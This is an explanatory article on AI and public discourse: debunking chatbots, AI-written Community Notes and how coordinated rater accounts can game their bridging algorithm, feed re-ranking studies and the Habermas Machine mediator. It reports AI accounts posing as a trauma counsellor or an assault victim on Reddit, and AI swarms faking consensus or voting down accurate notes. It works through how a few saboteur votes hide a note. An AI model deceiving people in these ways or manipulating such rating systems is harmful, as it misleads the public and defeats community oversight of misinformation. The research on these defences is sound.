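Believers who took part in the experiments were paid and did not know beforehand that the subject would be conspiracy theories. Anyone can try DebunkBot on a public website, but a person who is sure that the moon landing was faked has little reason to. If 1% of believers tried it and a quarter of those changed their minds, it would have persuaded one believer in 400. Those who tried it would probably also be more open-minded than most believers.

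A single message is easier to deliver than a conversation. AI can write corrections for everyone to read, as in the Community Notes programme on the social network X, so believers don't each have to start a chat. But these corrections can't address each person's own reasons for their belief, as the tailored message did.

Reaching people who haven't asked also raises the question of consent. In the original experiments, the researchers told participants they would be talking to a neutral AI, although its task was to change their minds. The later experiment suggests this concealment was unnecessary. People who knew the AI's aim moved by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for those who didn't. That difference could easily be chance, though the true reduction in effect could be as large as six points. An AI told only to inform did as well as one told to persuade. A public service could therefore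 state its purpose openly and present its evidence without rhetorical tricks, probably with little loss of effect.

Researchers at the University of Zurich, by contrast, secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a victim of sexual assault. The forum's members had asked for arguments, but had not agreed to receive them from an AI with an invented life story. The experiment became public in 2025, and after protests the researchers decided not to publish their results.

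### Who decides what is false

Someone also has to decide which beliefs need correcting. In Costello's experiments, a language model sorted participants' answers into conspiracy beliefs and others, and its classifications mostly matched those of human judges. An occasional error does little harm in a survey, but a public service that made such errors would sometimes try to talk people out of beliefs that didn't need correcting.

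Some conspiracies are real, and the evidence may come out only later. In the summer of 1972, official statements would have supported a chatbot told to argue that Richard Nixon's staff were not covering up the Watergate break-in. The risk of arguing against a true claim is greatest in the days after an event, when the least is known but correction could do the most good. It is safer for a model to point out what nobody knows yet, as the model did after the assassination attempt on Trump, than to defend an official account.

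Vitalik Buterin's distinction between cyber defence and info defence applies here because people disagree about who is attacking whom. The companies that build the models have much of the power to decide this. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a developer can tilt a public argument by choosing which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

Users might also come to defer to the model. If a chatbot is right about jet fuel, they may trust it on subjects where it is less reliable. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes an audit in which experts rated almost half of the answers from five popular chatbots as problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. The audit dates from February 2025, and newer models may do better. But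 Hackenburg's participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so users are unlikely to notice when a chatbot they have come to trust is wrong.

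## Community Notes: AI writers and human judges

A correction placed under a post reaches everyone who later sees the post, not only the people who talk to a debunking chatbot. The social network X publishes such corrections through Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes with links to sources, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes the public sees. AI systems have also written notes since September 2025, and in June 2026 they wrote more than half of those that X published, but only people rate the notes.

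The programme also offers an answer to the question of who decides what is false. X publishes a note if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, without approval from its staff or a panel of experts. Researchers use the term bridging for ranking content by this kind of approval instead of by total approval. Polis, a tool for public consultations, looks for agreement across groups in a similar way. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have started programmes like X's, and in 2025 Meta stopped paying professional fact-checkers in the United States.

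### How the algorithm chooses

A rater marks a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm, which *Birdwatch* (2022) describes, then models each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The mean is how favourably people rate notes in general, and the rater term is how generous this rater is. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint, a number that is positive on one side and negative on the other. The product of the two raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note term is the approval that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains. X publishes a note if its note term is at least 0.40 and marks it unhelpful if the term is −0.08 or below. Notes in between wait for more ratings.

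Suppose that the mean is 0.3, that all raters are equally generous, and that raters on the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1. All 90 raters on one side find a note helpful, and none of the 10 on the other side do. The model then has to satisfy two equations:

0.3 + note term + note's viewpoint = 1

0.3 + note term − note's viewpoint = 0

The solution is a note term of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.5, so the note stays hidden even though 90% of its raters liked it. Another note, which 75% of each side find helpful, has a viewpoint of 0 and a note term of 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, so X publishes it. The size of each side makes no difference here, so the one-sided note's term would still be 0.2 if 9,000 people had backed it instead of 90.

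The real calculation also penalises large values, so that a few ratings can't produce a high score. The penalty is five times as heavy for note terms as for viewpoints, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), so the model attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X publishes it.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past votes, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. It gives each rater a number, chosen to best explain the disagreements among them. On X, this number largely matches political leaning. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X uses only one number per rater to avoid mistaking chance for a pattern, and that X expects to add more as its data grow. Until then, people who vote alike on notes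 about party politics count as one camp, even if they are deeply divided over an issue like religion.

### Opening the programme to AI

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting both people and language models write notes, with only people rating them. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). They run Community Notes, so they are evaluating their own product, though they have published their AI writer's code.

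Anyone can apply to operate an AI writer. It must first write 50 test notes, at least 95% of them with working links, and pass automatic checks for abuse and opinionated language. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters accept minus the number they reject, divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The average human writer would score about 1.4%. AI writers write notes on posts for which users have requested a note or asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. Raters can see that a note is AI-written.

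By June 2026, 47 accounts had passed the test. Of these, 32 had submitted notes for rating, and 19 of them were still active. The largest operator is X itself, whose Community Writer runs several accounts. One model picks posts that are likely to end up with a published note. Two versions of Grok search the web and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. Once a note is open for rating, another model checks the votes every minute and withdraws the note if it seems bound to fail.

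Contributors can also ask for an AI-drafted note, which people then rate. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies these collaborative notes.

### How AI notes fare with raters

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the American think tank R Street Institute, covers the first seven months, when AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts.

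| Measure | Source | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, of all notes | R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Published, of notes that got a verdict | R Street | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time to a verdict | R Street | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Published, same set of posts | Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Median number of ratings | Li and Bakker | 22 | 51 |
| Average note term, same raters | Li and Bakker | 0.21 | 0.18 |

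The two sources disagree on whether AI notes are more likely to appear. R Street compares all notes, but AI writers work only on posts that users have flagged, with a quota that rewards them for picking promising ones. Its figures imply that about 20% of AI notes got a verdict, compared with 13% of human notes. So the AI notes' twofold lead comes more from getting a verdict at all than from being rated helpful once they get one.

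Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts, but the AI often wrote its notes later than people did. X sent the AI a post only after enough users had flagged that post, and people had written two thirds of their notes before the AI's appeared. Late notes collect fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human ones.

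Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about ten points higher than human notes on a 100-point scale, but right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. Overall, raters praised the AI's notes for their sources and neutral language more often than human notes. Raters who marked a note down were more likely to call it unnecessary if the AI wrote it (37% compared with 26%), often because the model had mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated pictures and videos because it had no tool for detecting them.

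None of these figures measures whether the notes are true. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes, and the subject has plenty of reliable sources. No comparable audit of AI-written notes appears to be public. Ratings are a poor substitute for an audit, because Hackenburg's participants hardly noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

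### More notes

By June 2026 the Community Writer alone produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while using 22% of the ratings. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of published notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. They consider the AI's work an addition to human work, partly because 42% of the posts that got a published note had no proposed human note. But a volunteer who sees a decent AI note has little reason to write another.

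A rough calculation suggests that they are mostly right. If the Community Writer's share was the same in September as in June, everyone else's published notes came to 0.48 × 1.86, or 89% of the total a year earlier. Other writers may therefore be getting about a tenth fewer notes published than a year earlier, a loss that AI more than made up for. AI may not have caused the decline. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites data showing that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024.

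### What a published note changes

Notes slow the spread of a post. Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that got a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that didn't, and estimated that a note cuts later reposts by 46%. Chuai and colleagues put the reduction at 62% and found that authors' odds of deleting the post doubled. In an experiment, Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trust a note explaining what is wrong with a post more than a general warning label.

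These effects begin only when the note appears. Slaughter and colleagues found only about 12% fewer reposts over a post's whole life, which implies that roughly three quarters of reposts come before the note. Researchers who studied 237,180 posts and their reposts likewise concluded in *Nature Communications* that notes often come too late for the most viral stage (quoted in Engadget, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, 2026).

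AI should help notes appear sooner, since a model can write one without waiting for a volunteer. Before AI writers were introduced, notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, according to Truong and colleagues. Posts now typically reach X's largest list for AI writers about three hours after publication, and a tenth reach it within nine minutes. When the Community Writer and someone else both propose a note on a post, the Community Writer is first 60% of the time. But ratings still take time, and in R Street's data AI notes received a verdict no faster than human ones.

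X also tries to reach people who saw a post before its note appeared. Anyone who liked, reposted or replied to the post gets a notification once the note has been up for 24 hours. In July 2026 Elon Musk, who controls X, promised to send direct messages as well, which are harder to overlook.

Many posts never get a note. In X's data up to January 2025, 88% of all proposed notes were still waiting for a verdict. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false posts it collected about the American midterm elections of November 2026. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the figure doesn't describe X as a whole. The two camps are also least likely to agree on subjects like elections, so bridging will publish the fewest notes where false claims may do the most political damage.

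More AI writing doesn't solve that problem. Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, built an AI writer for the midterms and approves each of its notes herself. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, published in her newsletter Agents of Influence, she reports two difficulties. Rumours often concern something that happened an hour ago in one polling place, so there may be no reliable source yet. Raters may also leave an accurate, neutrally worded note unpublished.

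### Accounts that pretend to disagree

Bridging makes simple vote-stuffing useless because extra votes from one side don't raise the note term. Bridging is more vulnerable to accounts that pretend to come from both sides.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that AI makes such pretence easy. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post the same text at the same time, and investigators caught them by looking for similarities too great to be coincidence. Each member of a swarm can have its own slang, photograph and posting hours.

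The effect they fear most is synthetic consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm can make one view appear popular in several communities that normally disagree. In Community Notes, the swarm's accounts could behave like ordinary raters for months and then vote together to publish a misleading note or hide an accurate one.

Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that in Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. People ran that campaign by hand, and the paper argues that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held it back. Better and cheaper posts would still have to reach people outside the small group that saw most of the 2016 material.

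The evidence on ratings is more direct. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested the core formula on X's past data, not on the live site. In that test, coordinated accounts could lift up to 10.7% of the lower-scoring notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings per note. The figure overstates the present risk because the test left out some of X's safeguards. X looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly vote alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

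The study also led X to add a safeguard. X asks some contributors to rate a note, recalculates the score from their ratings alone, and holds the note back if the result differs too much from the full score. If it asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample. Several of the researchers work for X, so they could introduce the defence before publishing the weakness, much as the Paraphrase team did with DNA screening.

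Hiding an accurate note is easier than publishing a false one, because each camp in effect has a veto. In the earlier example, each side has 20 raters, and 75% of them find the note helpful. If three raters on one side are saboteurs who always vote against it, approval on that side falls to about 64% and the note term to 0.39. Three votes out of 40 are enough to hide the note. Most of X's safeguards work by holding notes back, so they don't help a note that saboteurs have voted down. Only the search for accounts that vote alike might restore it, by discarding their ratings.

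Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Coordinated saboteurs who made up 5% to 20% of the raters could suppress nearly all the helpful notes that leaned towards one side, while leaving notes that leaned the other way unharmed. In X's real data, 5% of all raters would be nearly 58,000 accounts, but an attacker needs to control only 5% of the people who rate the notes it targets. In most simulated conditions, the algorithm hid over 40% of helpful notes even without saboteurs, though that figure depends on assumptions about how real people vote.

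People already suppress notes without AI. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a conspiracy account, Shadow of Ezra, that asked its more than 160,000 Telegram followers to vote down a note correcting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note became public about three hours after the post and lost its helpful status about a day later. The followers may not be the only reason, but the magazine's researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this account and another. A swarm of AI accounts wouldn't need to recruit followers to vote down a note.

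### Defences against swarms

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor accounts continuously for unlikely coordination, with public audits of the results. Their detectors would flag accounts for how they act together rather than what they say, so nobody would have to rule on what is true. They suggest testing these detectors on simulated swarms, because defenders can't see how real ones make decisions. Users could also choose to have suspicious posts labelled or hidden.

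Detectors can produce false positives because real supporters of a cause also post in bursts and repeat each other. Silencing those supporters would help the propagandist. Attackers can also train their agents to imitate such movements. The paper's goal is therefore to make swarms expensive and risky to run, not impossible.

Requiring proof that each account belongs to a person would most directly raise an attacker's costs. X already asks raters for a verified phone number, which Selvam and colleagues estimate costs an attacker about $3 a month per account. Stricter checks would exclude people without identity documents and endanger dissidents who need anonymity, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest a compromise in which users prove they are real people and periodically renew the proof, but can still post anonymously. They would also require platforms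 to exclude fake engagement from rankings and payments, and they propose an international network of researchers to publish verified reports of influence campaigns.

They are wary of countering malicious swarms with defensive ones. Honest agents can't use the deception and outrage that make malicious agents effective, and a government could turn a defensive swarm on its critics. They would allow defensive agents only with clear labels and independent oversight, and only where someone has verified the manipulation.

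### Tired raters and approving raters

AI can write notes far faster than volunteers can rate them. In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. So far, AI writers have used raters' time well. In R Street's data, it took 304 ratings to get one AI note published, compared with 908 for a human note. The Community Writer saves more time by withdrawing notes early, sometimes after only three ratings. This gives the first raters a great deal of power, and they could include saboteurs.

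Raters may also come to rely on AI. About 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited Grok as a source. X's own AI writer learns from past ratings what people approve of, and its checking models discard drafts that people would probably reject. In June it drafted notes on 76,787 posts from its largest list and submitted notes on 8,981 of them, and raters accepted notes on 946. People still made the final choice, but from notes the models predicted they would like. A true correction that one camp resents is the most likely to be discarded before any rater sees it.

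Half of the published notes now come from the company that runs the platform, whose owner posts political claims. The Community Writer gets its posts through the same public interface as other AI writers and has the same quotas. Outsiders can read its code and notes. NewsGuard found at least four false claims about the midterms on Musk's account, none with a note, but 93% of the false posts in the sample had no note either, so this doesn't show favouritism.

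## Re-ranking social media feeds to reduce hostility

Community Notes adds a correction to a single post, but a platform's ranking algorithm determines which posts people see. Most platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. This can favour hostile posts, because people often reply to things that anger them.

Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan con los* (2026) reports that these users mostly followed accounts that matched their values, while the algorithm tended to promote posts that clashed with those values. X gave a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, though replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. If every other interaction had counted as a like, replies would have carried about two thirds of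 the total weight.

X may have changed this since. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote in August 2026 that X had greatly reduced rage-inducing content by boosting replies to friends' posts, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Nobody outside X appears to have confirmed his claim.

A language model can read posts as they arrive and rank them by something other than engagement. Researchers have tested whether this reduces affective polarisation, which is dislike of people in the opposing political camp rather than disagreement about policy. They usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Some studies use only the rating of the other party's supporters. Others use the gap between that rating and the one people give their own side, which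 can shrink because people like their opponents more or because they like their own side less.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested re-ranking without X's help. They built a browser extension that intercepted X's algorithmic "For You" feed and rearranged the posts before they appeared on screen. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

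A small classifier first picked out the political posts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then checked each one for eight attitudes that other researchers had identified as threats to democracy. These were dislike of the other party's supporters, unwillingness to mix with them, rejection of facts that favour their views, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, and support for undemocratic practices, for undemocratic candidates and for partisan violence. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. *Social Media Research Tool Lowers the Political Temperature* (Zaske, 2026) gives calls to jail the other party's supporters as an example.

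The researchers ran two experiments at once and randomly assigned each volunteer to one of them. Within each experiment, volunteers had an equal chance of being placed in the treatment group or in a control group that kept its normal feed. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts down in the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days, and the treatment then ran for seven days.

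The extension multiplied a hostile post's position by its score and by ten, then moved the post down that many places. A post in third place with a score of five would drop 150 places, more than the 94 posts the median participant saw in a day. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still read it.

The researchers recruited participants between 7 July and 14 August 2024, a period in which Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. The 1,256 people who completed the study were American Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts.

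| Result compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, a day after the experiment (points) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while reading the feed (points) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while reading the feed (points) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
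| Sadness while reading the feed (points) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects with the long-term growth of hostility between American parties. They estimate that a change of 2.1 points equals about three years of that growth, or about 0.7 points a year. The true effect of moving posts down could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points, equivalent to anything from under three months to almost six years. The comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, since someone who rated the other party at 20 would on average rate it at about 22 after a week. The researchers did not check whether the difference lasted beyond the next day, and the effects on anger and sadness had gone by the final survey.

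Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of which were hostile before the experiment began. Removing about 15 of those had an effect of roughly the same size as adding about four. This may be because the added posts were among the most hostile available, but both estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

The paid volunteers' guesses about what the researchers wanted to hear seem unlikely to explain much of the result, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. The effect of re-ranking was also similar for Democrats and Republicans.

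### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Earlier field experiments had mostly found no effect on polarisation. Researchers working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, feeds without reshared posts, or feeds with fewer posts from like-minded sources, and users' feelings towards the other party did not measurably change. In 2026, Gauthier and colleagues reported the same result from switching X users between the platform's algorithmic and chronological feeds. None of these experiments targeted hostile posts, which may be why they found no effect and Piccardi's team did.

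In January 2024, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) invited researchers to submit better ranking algorithms and offered $60,000 in prizes. The organisers later tested three algorithms from the competition and two others that use classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped to fund the work.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension. Each person either got one of the five algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit or was in a control group. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election, but the algorithms had been running for only about three to four months when participants answered the last survey in January 2025.

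The polarisation index combined the thermometer gap with how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The table shows how far the index fell in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Fall in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that show reasoning, curiosity or compassion | Not significant |
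| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | 0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news sources, up to 15% of the feed | 0.044 |
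| All five together | | 0.027 |

A fall of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the treated groups would be less polarised than a random person from the control group 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the algorithms had no effect. The thermometer gap narrowed by about 1.5 points, which Stray and colleagues equate with two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarisation.

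They also call the result similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure is the change in warmth towards the other party alone. The 1.5 points are a change in the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other. Part of that change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so warmth towards opponents rose by less than 1.5 points.

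The pooled result is barely statistically significant. All five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so than five separate experiments would be, because the algorithms share a control group. Saveski and Bernstein, who worked on the X experiment, also contributed to the challenge, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

The algorithms did not change several outcomes that matter more than a thermometer rating, including support for partisan violence and people's beliefs about how much the other side supports it. The researchers also found no effect on empathy with the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people who got extra news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

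These null results fit into a wider dispute about affective polarisation. Many scholars think it weakens support for democratic rules and can lead to violence, while others have found little evidence of either. If the sceptics are right, feeling warmer towards opponents does little to protect democracy.

Many participants also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the last survey. The researchers had hoped for up to 12,000. The dropout rate did not differ measurably between the groups, so dropout probably didn't distort the comparison, but people who keep a research extension for months may not resemble other users.

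The effect might well be larger if a platform adopted such an algorithm. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, and most people use social media mainly on phones. Politicians and journalists might also write differently if outrage brought them less attention, but this is the researchers' conjecture, which an experiment on scattered individuals can't test. One-off interventions have had larger immediate effects, averaging 5.4 points in a review by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood. The reviewers doubted that those effects last or that anyone could repeat the interventions for a whole population.

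Propagandists would also adapt. Jigsaw's classifiers give posts higher scores for personal stories and signs of compassion, and a malicious AI swarm could easily write false claims that way. Ranking posts by tone reduces open abuse but does little to protect against politely worded deception.

### What platforms stand to lose

Platforms earn money from attention, so they have a reason to refuse any change that reduces it. In the challenge, people with the new algorithms spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's reported experience, which makes it the most promising of the five for a platform.

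Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, likes, reposts or time spent, but their experiment could have missed a real one. The group shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of the posts they viewed, compared with 0.74% in its control group. The difference may be due to chance, but a platform would want to check before changing the feeds of hundreds of millions of people.

Engagement may also recover. According to people who work at platforms, Nieman Lab reports, engagement sometimes falls after a well-meant change and then slowly rises above its old level, but the company has usually cancelled the test by then.

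A browser extension doesn't need the platform's permission, but it can rearrange only the posts that the platform sends. It also adds a delay of a second or more and can stop working when the platform changes its code.

### Who sets the criteria

Moving posts down because of their content is a form of control over speech. Chenyan Jia, a co-author of the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because of possible "censorship concerns". The difference between down-ranking and removal is smaller than it sounds, since participants saw 91% fewer hostile posts. But a feed has to show posts in some order, and giving a reply 27 times the weight of a like also affects whose speech people see.

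The definition of hostility is open to political dispute. A post warning that a candidate will ignore an election result could be partisan abuse or an accurate prediction, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone. GPT-3.5 classed 34% of political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. This may reflect real differences between the posts, but a Republican could reasonably question whether the definitions are neutral.

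Classifiers can also measure the wrong thing. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly responded to comment length, and one for profanity because it flagged too many constructive comments.

Platforms currently set the ranking criteria, usually in secret, and their owners may have political interests. A government that took over the task could hide its critics' posts. Academics have less to gain from abusing the power, but voters can't remove them. Who sets the criteria matters because, in the X experiment, the same extension made some people warmer towards their opponents and others colder, and most of them noticed nothing.

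A platform could also ask both camps, as Community Notes does by looking for approval from people who usually disagree. Diverse Approval imitated this cheaply by using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to estimate how much an average Republican and an average Democrat would value each post. Nobody systematically checked those estimates against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats, so the algorithm had little of the legitimacy that actual votes would give it.

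William Brady and colleagues tried to avoid judging content. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they compared several feeds on the social network Bluesky, including one that limited the influence of its most extreme users. According to Northwestern University (2026), feeds ranked by engagement amplified moral outrage and political content and made it harder for people to perceive the network's social norms. The feed that limited extreme users showed less toxic content, although it wasn't designed to detect toxicity, and users' overall experience was comparable. "We're not making any claims about what is good or bad," Brady said in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*. But someone still has to define an extreme user, and a definition based on distance from the average could also silence an unpopular minority that is right.

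Users could also choose how their feeds are ranked. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. MySky, a feed on Bluesky, lets users set the balance between engagement and constructiveness with a slider and explains why each post appeared. It had more than 60,000 users by the end of August, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). Its constructiveness score builds on the Jigsaw classifiers from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, so users can choose how much constructiveness counts but not how it is measured.

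Letting users choose how their feeds are re-ranked makes re-ranking much easier to defend, because nobody has to accept another person's idea of a good conversation. It probably also weakens the effect on society, since people who already dislike outrage will ask for more constructive posts, while those who enjoy it can leave the setting alone or ask for fewer. A platform could instead push hostile posts down by default, publish its criteria and let anyone switch the setting off. Most people rarely change default settings, so this would reach far more of them than a voluntary tool, but it would also leave whoever sets the default with much of the power that user choice was meant to remove.

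## The Habermas Machine: AI as mediator in group discussion

An AI mediator gives a small group a disputed question and helps its members find an answer most of them can accept, whereas re-ranking a feed only changes what people read about the other camp. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built at Google DeepMind and presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people who reason together under fair conditions will come to agree.

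The machine does what human mediators call caucusing. It collects each person's views separately and then makes a proposal to the whole group, and the members never talk to each other.

### From five opinions to one statement

Most groups had five members. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The opinions averaged 65 words and usually included reasons.

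A language model read all the opinions and drafted 16 possible group statements. A second, much smaller model then estimated how much each member would agree with each draft, based only on what that member had written. These estimates gave a predicted ranking of the drafts for each member, and a voting rule combined the rankings to pick a winner.

The machine ran this election several times, which gave the group a few statements to compare. The members ranked these themselves, and the same voting rule determined the winner. Each member then wrote a private criticism of the winning statement. The machine used the opinions, the criticisms and the winning statement to produce revised statements, and the members ranked those too. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the best revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

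Both models were versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings. They also tested the system with some parts removed to find out which ones mattered. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election, a step missing from a chatbot that simply summarises a discussion, contributed most to the statements' approval.

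### Why the voting rule matters

Suppose that five people rank three drafts as follows.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

If the group counted only first choices, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last with one. A would then beat C by 3 to 2 in a run-off, and two of the five people would get the draft they like least.

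Comparing the drafts in pairs gives a different winner. B beats A by 3 to 2, because the fifth person and the two who prefer C all rank B above A. B beats C by the same margin, and nobody ranks B last. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which picks the draft that beats every other draft in pairs whenever one exists.

The rule also stops near-copies from splitting the vote. A model that writes 16 drafts from the same five opinions will probably repeat itself. If three of the five people prefer draft A to draft C, but one of the three puts a near-copy of A first, A and C tie on first choices. The rule compares drafts in pairs, so A still beats C by 3 to 2.

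A ranking records only the order of the drafts, so people can't gain influence by exaggerating how much they dislike one, as they could if the machine added up ratings. But they can still lie about the order. If the two supporters of A falsely rank B last, A beats C by 3 to 2, C beats B by 4 to 1, and B beats A by 3 to 2, so no draft beats both others. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins, scoring each chain by its narrowest win. C's direct win over B has four votes, while B's chain to C, through A, has only three, so B drops out. A and C have equally strong chains to each other and tie. By lying, A's supporters give up B, the compromise that was certain to win, for an even chance of getting C, the draft they like least.

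The result of the simulated election also depends on the second model's predictions. If it wrongly predicts that the fifth person prefers A to B, three people appear to put A first, and A wins. Tessler and colleagues warn that such a model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. The members can correct the mistake when they vote afterwards, but only if B is among the statements they see.

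### What the 2024 paper found

The researchers ran all their experiments in Britain in 2023, with models that are now several generations old. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements the group liked. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

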